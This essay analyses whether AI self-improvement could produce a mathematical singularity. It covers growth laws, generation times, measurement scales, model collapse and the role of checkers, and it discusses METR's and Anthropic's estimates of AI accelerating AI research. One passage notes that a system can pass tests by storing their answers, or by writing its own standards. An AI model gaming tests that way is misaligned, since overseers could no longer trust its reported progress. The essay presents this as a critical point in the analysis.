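When *r* is above 1, *A*^(1−*r*) shrinks towards zero as *A* grows, so the left side stays below 1/(*r* − 1). *A* therefore becomes infinite after a time of 1/((*r* − 1)*k*). The table uses *k* = 0.1 per year.

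| *r* | *A* after 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years | After 19 years | Becomes infinite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 3.80 | Never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 6.69 | Never |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 3.31 | 4 | 400 | At 20 years |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Infinite | – | At 10 years |

With *r* = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years. With *r* = 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes 6.9 years.

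Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists get values of *r* above 1. In a standard model of research, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The model also includes β, which is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and *A* is how efficiently it uses them, then doubling *A* also doubles the research workforce, so *r* = 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, *r* is 1.3 and there is a singularity, but if β is 0.8, *r* is 0.9 and there is none.

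Sandberg (2009) concluded in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in such models. But Ord points out that this version models an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than intelligence, and each unit of labour could be no cleverer than before.

### The general condition

Other growth laws are possible. If d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the total time to infinity from a starting level *A*₀ is

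∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

There is a singularity if *f* stays positive and this integral converges to a finite number. For the power law *kA*^*r*, the integral converges whenever *r* is above 1, so any power law that produces faster-than-exponential growth also reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws.

Suppose that *f*(*A*) = 0.1 × *A* ln *A* and *A* starts at 2.72. After 10 years *A* is about 15, after 20 years it is about 1,600, and after 30 years it is about 530 million. The growth rate keeps rising, but *A* is finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm brings back a singularity, at 10 years. Kurzweil, the person most associated with the singularity, preferred the model without one. He found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

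The integral extends to infinity, so observations over a finite range cannot determine its value. Suppose two systems have identical records for 9.99 years, both following *f*(*A*) = 0.1*A*² until *A* reaches 1,000. If the first continues to follow this law, its *A* becomes infinite about four days later. If the second switches to *f*(*A*) = 100*A*, which has the same value at *A* = 1,000, its growth becomes exponential and *A* remains finite at all later times.

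Growth that looks exponential can also end in a singularity. A system that grows at a rate of 0.1*A* per year looks exponential for the 69 years it takes to reach 1,000. If its growth rate then switches to 0.0001*A*², it reaches a singularity ten years later. Ord concludes that measured returns are only limited evidence for or against a coming singularity, unless there is a strong reason to trust a particular formula. Even with a trusted formula, small errors matter when *r* is close to 1. With *k* = 0.1, an *r* of 1.01 gives a singularity in 1,000 years, while an *r* of 0.99 gives none.

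### Doomsday on a Friday

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) applied this kind of growth to human population. It assumed that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population grows faster per person. Fitting this model to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 gave a typical error of about 7% and an *r* of about 2.01. In the fitted model, the population becomes infinite in 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, which the paper gave as Friday, 13 November 2026.

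That day has now passed. The fitted formula gives about 17 billion people in 2016 and more than 200 billion at the start of 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) puts the actual figure at just over 8 billion, and quotes a historian who found the projections fairly accurate until about 1993. The growth rate had already peaked in 1970, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette). People chose to have fewer children, and the equation had no term for that. Von Foerster and colleagues recognized that people might do this, and proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the birth rate down.

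Refitting the curve to later data changes the date. Johansen and Sornette estimated 2052, plus or minus ten years. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data up to 2023 and extrapolated the hyperbolic part of the curve to 2030. A good fit to two thousand years of data was evidently not enough to establish that the growth would continue for another seventy years.

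Some writers have fitted similar curves to lists of milestones in the history of the universe, such as the first stars, farming and the internet. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives a fit for one such list in which the number of milestones per year is 2.054/(2029 − *t*), where *t* is the calendar year. By this formula, milestones comparable to the invention of farming would occur about every year and a half in 2026, and there would be infinitely many in 2029. Bellina and colleagues warn against using these curves for long-term prediction. Another weakness is that the lists' compilers probably find recent events easier to remember and harder to leave out.

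### Why cycles matter

Bellina and colleagues also found that these singularities disappear when the same models are written in discrete steps. This matters for AI because a new system can't contribute to research until it is built.

No growth law can produce a singularity if *A* changes only in cycles of fixed length, because each cycle adds a finite amount to a finite number, and only finitely many cycles come before any given date. Suppose *r* = 2 and *k* = 0.1 again, but *A* changes only once a year, by adding 0.1*A*². After 10 years, when the continuous version is infinite, *A* is 6.1. It reaches about 400 after 14 years and a number with 104 digits after 20.

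A singularity therefore requires the cycles themselves to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time, and proves that a feedback process has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.
- The gains in *A* add up to infinity.

Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) describes a process that meets both. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of doubling it. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so speed grows without limit within four years.

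Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. After four years the computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. After five years they are about 260,000 times as fast. The growth has become exponential, with a doubling time of one month.

Doubling time is easy to confuse with generation time. In the example with yearly steps, *A* doubles about 170 times during the twentieth year, or once every two days on average, but the generation time is still a year. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that a singularity is coming.

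Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't guarantee either of Ord's conditions. Even if every machine designs a better one, each improvement might be half the size of the one before, so ability goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and never passes 2.

### What would stop the growth

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better pretraining run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies AI's long-term effects, similarly ranks software as the fastest feedback loop and chip production as the slowest.

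This argument against a singularity is very strong, because it works with any minimum cycle time above zero. But it is much less reassuring than it sounds, because a minimum of a thousandth of a second would rule out a singularity and still allow about 32 billion cycles a year.

Ability may have a ceiling too. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments and face systems too chaotic to predict. Progress might stop long before reasoning became perfect, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, or at a weakness that the first system passed on to its successors. Different explosions could therefore end at very different levels of ability, so knowing that one had happened wouldn't be enough to tell how capable the resulting machines were.

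Ord finds it plausible that the minimum generation time would take effect before the ceiling. Progress would then start at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage, speed up as AI took over the work, and settle at a much faster exponential rate once the cycles could get no shorter. Ability would level off as it neared the ceiling. Growth would be faster than exponential only while the rate was climbing, and fitting a curve to that period alone might wrongly suggest a singularity. The order is a judgement, since a system could also reach its ceiling while the cycles were still getting shorter.

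### An explosion or a straight line

All of this depends on what *A* measures. When *r* = 2, *k* = 0.1 and *A* starts at 1, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*). If we define a new measure, *B* = 1 − 1/*A*, then *B* = 0.1*t*, which is a straight line.

| Year | *A* | ln *A* | *B* = 1 − 1/*A* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
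| 10 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |

*A* and *B* always rank systems in the same order, and every value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other. Yet a plot of *A* shows an explosion in year 10, while a plot of *B* shows steady progress to a score of 1.

The relabelling can have an ordinary meaning. If *A* is the average number of tasks per mistake, *B* is the proportion of tasks done correctly. A machine that gets half its tasks wrong has *A* = 2, and one that gets 1% wrong has *A* = 100. At the singularity, the machine makes no mistakes, like a good calculator doing short sums. Ord compares this singularity to the apparent one at the edge of a black hole, which physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

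Ord warns that METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. It measures how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

Some changes of scale preserve a singularity. As the table shows, taking the logarithm of *A* leaves the singularity in year 10, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. In this respect, "singularity" is a more robust description than "exponential". A chess program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially, by 78% a year, and the two descriptions are equally correct.

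A claim that intelligence will have a singularity means nothing until someone specifies how to measure intelligence. Several of the exact measures rule out a singularity because they have a maximum. The Legg-Hutter score can't exceed 1, and the AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed can't exceed 100%. Fagan's work per nat, however, tends to infinity as a computer becomes reversible, even if the computer does nothing new.

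One could choose a measure with a natural unit, such as the amount of work AI researchers do. A singularity in that measure would at least mean something definite, namely unlimited labour. Even so, Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would let current kinds of AI excel at everything, because much of their recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Definitions that list conditions

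Some authors define the singularity without a growth curve. *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires accelerated growth in some quantity and a resulting discontinuity in human history. This definition is close to what most people mean, and it doesn't require anything to become infinite. But it isn't exact, because historians would have to agree on what counts as a discontinuity.

A singularity could also be defined as the turning point of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists this among the possible meanings. The turning point has a finite value and a date, but it too depends on the scale. The logistic, the usual S-curve, has a turning point halfway to its ceiling, but the growth of its logarithm slows from the beginning, so the logarithm has no turning point.

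*Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) gives two conditions for a singularity. An artificial being must first attain superhuman intelligence. It and each of its successors must then create a better machine, and the percentage improvement must never fall from one generation to the next.

If each generation is 10% better than the one before and takes a year, ability grows exponentially, with no singularity in the mathematical sense. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many generations fit into ten years. Rosenbloom's conditions don't mention time, so they cover both cases.

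Rosenbloom also measures intelligence by how closely a system approximates an ideal, and doubts that there is enough room above human level for such growth to last. Suppose the first superhuman machine is at 80% of the ideal. A 10% improvement takes it to 88% and another to 96.8%, but a third would take it past 100%. If "better" instead means closing half the remaining gap, the scores go 80%, 90%, 95%, 97.5% and can keep rising forever. The choice of scale again decides whether a singularity is possible. Nobody could confirm a singularity by observation, since the next generation might always be the first to fall short.

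In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues offer what they call a formal metric. Their conditions for a singularity are that someone achieves AGI, that it can replicate, and that it becomes visible. They consider replication and visibility practically assured, since machines can copy machines and secrets get out, so only AGI remains in doubt. These conditions don't require acceleration, although the paper says that such a machine could improve itself.

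To estimate how likely AGI is, Lara and colleagues list nine abilities, including learning, creativity and initiative, and give each a starting probability of 50%. They then use Bayes's rule to update these probabilities on seven achievements, such as Deep Blue's win at chess. For example, an Atari-playing program and the Go program AlphaGo raise the probability for integrating different kinds of intelligence to 92%. The nine final probabilities average 83%, which they report as the probability that AGI will come about.

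The average is the wrong calculation if AGI needs all nine abilities. If the abilities are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives about 14%. The figure could be higher if the abilities tend to arrive together, but it can't exceed 50%, because two of the nine were still at 50%. The probabilities are also largely subjective. Even a well-founded probability that AGI will arrive would be a forecast, which doesn't help anyone recognise a singularity or measure how close one is.

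### Fast growth without a singularity

People rarely use the word "singularity" in its strict sense. Genewein and colleagues note that it has become a common name for the outcome of any rapid take-off in AI, even if growth never becomes infinite. This loose usage is understandable, because the difference between singular growth and other very fast growth may matter little in practice.

Two of Ord's examples show that a process without a singularity can stay far ahead of one with a singularity for a century. In the first, every cycle multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, and the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* of a year. These times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second, the *n*th cycle adds only 1/*n* to *A* but takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, and *A* becomes infinite after about 100.6 years. If both start at 1, the first passes a 600-digit number in just over two years, while the second has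 reached only about 500 after a century.

Someone preparing for a dangerous machine needs to know when *A* will pass some particular level. In the earlier example with *r* = 2, the continuous version passes 100 after 9.9 years, and the version with yearly steps passes it in the fourteenth year. That delay of about four years is valuable, but it is a much smaller difference than the one between their values after ten years, which are infinity and 6.1.

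Faster-than-exponential growth also means that an ability multiplies more during a delay of a given length if the delay starts later. Ord considers an ability whose growth rate is 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, which never leads to a singularity. Suppose a government needs six months to review a new system. If it starts at once, the ability grows about sixfold during the review. If it starts a year later, the ability grows about 8,000-fold. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that human institutions work much more slowly than such changes would require.

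Growth doesn't have to be faster than exponential to cause this problem. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the curve would keep its shape, with no singularity or turning point to define, but society would still have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

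## What would count as a machine improving itself?

When a machine helps to build its successor, the result may be better, worse or no different. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion holds only if the successor is better, and also better at building the next one. Zenil and colleagues analysed the simplest way a model could try to improve itself, which is to train on its own output.

### Copying the previous model

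Suppose an old model writes a large amount of text, and a developer trains a new model to predict it. If *Q* stands for the old model's probabilities and *R* for the new model's, the new model's average loss is

*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

The entropy *H*(*Q*) is fixed. *D* is the number of extra bits the new model needs because its probabilities differ from the old model's, and it is zero only when *R* = *Q*. The best possible successor by this standard is therefore an exact copy.

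Suppose the old model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and a new model is trained on the old model's answers. The training would penalise a new model that gives the right answer 90% of the time, because its loss would be 1.10 bits, compared with 0.88 bits for one that copies the old model.

Real training uses a limited sample, so the copy is never exact, but random errors don't improve the model. Suppose a model of a fair coin produces 100 tosses, and its successor adopts whatever share of heads turns up. After many generations of this, the model will produce only heads or only tails. The chance that two tosses differ starts at 50% and falls on average by a hundredth of its value each generation, so it averages about 18% after 100 generations. Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse.

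### Adding outside data

Zenil and colleagues next let each generation learn from a mixture. A share α of the data comes from a fixed outside source *P*, and the rest comes from the current model:

*Q*ₜ₊₁ = α*P* + (1 − α)*Q*ₜ

Each generation multiplies the model's error, *Q* − *P*, by 1 − α. After several generations, the remaining fraction of the starting error is the product of the (1 − α) terms.

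If the shares of outside data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so 1/(*t* + 1) of the error remains after *t* generations. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)) after *t* generations, so more than half of the error always remains.

| Generations | Error left with shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Error left with shares 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … |
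| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| In the limit | 0% | 50% |

Both sets of shares shrink towards zero, but only the first adds up to infinity. Provided that no single generation uses outside data alone, the shares remove the whole error if and only if they add up to infinity. If the model starts by giving an answer a probability of 50% when the outside source gives it 90%, the first set brings it as close to 90% as anyone likes, while the second leaves it at just under 70% forever.

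The calculation assumes unlimited samples. When samples are limited, random errors must also become small compared with the correction. Zenil and colleagues show that this happens if the number of outside examples per generation grows without limit as well. For instance, successive generations might train on 4, 9 and 16 examples, of which 2, 3 and 4 come from outside, so the number of outside examples rises even though their share falls.

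So the result rules out improvement from pure self-imitation, and it shows that correction can fade too quickly to remove an old mistake. It doesn't show that developers must keep some minimum share of human data, a claim that Zenil and colleagues consider too strong. It also doesn't address whether a system could surpass the outside source, because the best outcome in this model is a perfect match with *P*. If *P* is human writing, a perfect match reproduces human mistakes too.

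### Checkers instead of data

Correction can also come from a checker that rejects bad output. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. If the checker reliably throws out the wrong answers, a successor that imitates the rest will be right every time. The successor still learns only by imitation, so the improvement comes from the checker.

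The result is quite different if the model judges its own answers and keeps each one with a probability equal to its confidence in it. If the model starts out right 30% of the time, the right answer makes up 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, of what it keeps, and about 3% after another round. A model that started at 70% would rise to 84% and then 97%. Judging its own answers makes the model more likely to give the answer it already gave most often, which helps only where that answer was right.

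A chess program can therefore improve by playing millions of games against itself, because the rules determine who wins. Zenil and colleagues give two similar cases: a proof checker can reject an invalid proof however confident the model is, and a computer can run a rewritten program to test whether it is faster. In all three cases, the system would still receive outside correction even if it used no human data.

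Zenil and colleagues accept that a closed system can't create information, but not that a model with only a proof checker could therefore never learn anything new. If one of 1,024 boxes holds a coin, the contents of the boxes determine where it is, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who has opened half of the boxes has gained only 5.5 bits on average. They can learn more by opening more boxes, even though this adds nothing to what the boxes contain. Searching for a proof is similar, since the axioms already determine which theorems follow.

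A harder problem is that a checker corrects only what it tests. A program that stores the answers to ten test cases will pass all ten and may fail on everything else. Zenil and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion would involve skills that nobody has a fixed test for, so the system would have to improve its tests too. The more of its own standards it writes, the harder it is to tell whether it is improving or only meeting those standards.

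They conclude that self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", meaning that a system builds explicit structures, such as programs or equations, and tests them. Any neural network that does this counts, so the requirement is a less serious obstacle for language models than it sounds. They say Fable and Astra already do some of it. The requirement therefore excludes a model that only imitates itself, but leading companies don't build their models that way.

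### Autonomy is a different condition

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Taken literally, this definition doesn't require the successor to be better. It also excludes a laboratory where AI makes research a hundred times as fast but a person approves each training run, although that laboratory would have the feedback that worried Good.

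Zenil and colleagues distinguish working without people from working without outside correction, since a system that runs without people can still depend on instruments, experiments and checkers to correct it. For an intelligence explosion, the more useful questions are whether the successor is better by an outside standard, and whether a better successor makes the next round of improvement faster or larger.

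### Computer-checked proofs

Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026. They include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups and hundreds of manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Whether the proof passes is about as independent as a standard can be, though passing doesn't show that a theorem is interesting or that its formal version matches what people meant.

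However, a correct proof improves mathematics without changing the machine. It becomes part of a feedback loop if developers train the next model on successful proofs, or if the result makes AI research more efficient. Genewein and colleagues also mention AI systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices and better chip circuits. These discoveries are closer to self-improvement, because neural networks run on chips and spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The size of the effect would still depend on how much of the total work each discovery speeds up.

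### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

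The figure measures who leads the work, not how good the results are, and it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model that led every project and made no progress would score 100%. The rise since February shows that Anthropic is delegating much more, which is necessary for full automation, but that alone isn't evidence of improvement.

Even the effect on speed is hard to infer. If the tasks Claude led used to take 26% of the time and now take none, the whole job takes 74% as long, which makes research only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger if Claude also helps with work that people lead, or does experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

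### METR's estimate

METR measured results instead. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose on an index of many benchmarks before and after October 2025. They could include unreleased models, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the day most employees could start using each model as one useful date for it.

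| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old pace. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

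This is much better evidence of self-improvement than the 26% figure, since benchmarks provide a standard outside the model and AI seems to be helping newer models do better on them. But the estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or another language model can grade. Errors are easiest to correct on such tasks, so the loop should work best there. METR doesn't know whether messier work is speeding up as much.

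Whether progress has become twice as fast depends on the scale used to measure it, as does whether it reaches a singularity. Suppose a company's models rise from 100 to 120 points on an index in two years, and then to 140 in one more. The pace in points has doubled. But if ability doubles every 10 points, the pace in ability has increased eightfold, and part of that increase would have happened even if the models had kept gaining points at the old rate.

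Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true factor was above or below 2.

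Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A forecast is enough because the policy's wording is "observe or expect".

### One jump or a continuing rise?

A doubling in the rate of improvement doesn't necessarily come from feedback. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding agents, since they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

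This explanation is plausible for the start of the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, and its 80% applies only to the current speed-up. But the 80% is a guess, and readers can't check the reasoning behind it very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative.

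Even if AI caused the whole doubling, progress might continue at the new speed without accelerating further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which a higher score on the index means more useful AI labour, which increases the total research effort, which raises the score again. The question is whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more computing power. If each round of the loop takes the same time, progress speeds up when each gain leads to a larger one and slows down when it leads to a smaller one.

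Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. The evidence for an explosion does seem weaker, because one comparison between two periods can't show whether the rate is still rising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts substantially in response to the findings. They now all expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, an AI company will reach the point in 2027 where it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

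Measurements during 2027 could help separate the explanations. If late reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's models should keep improving at roughly the new rate. If the feedback is strong, the rate should keep rising after researchers subtract the effect of new chips, both at Anthropic and at other companies that use AI in the same way.
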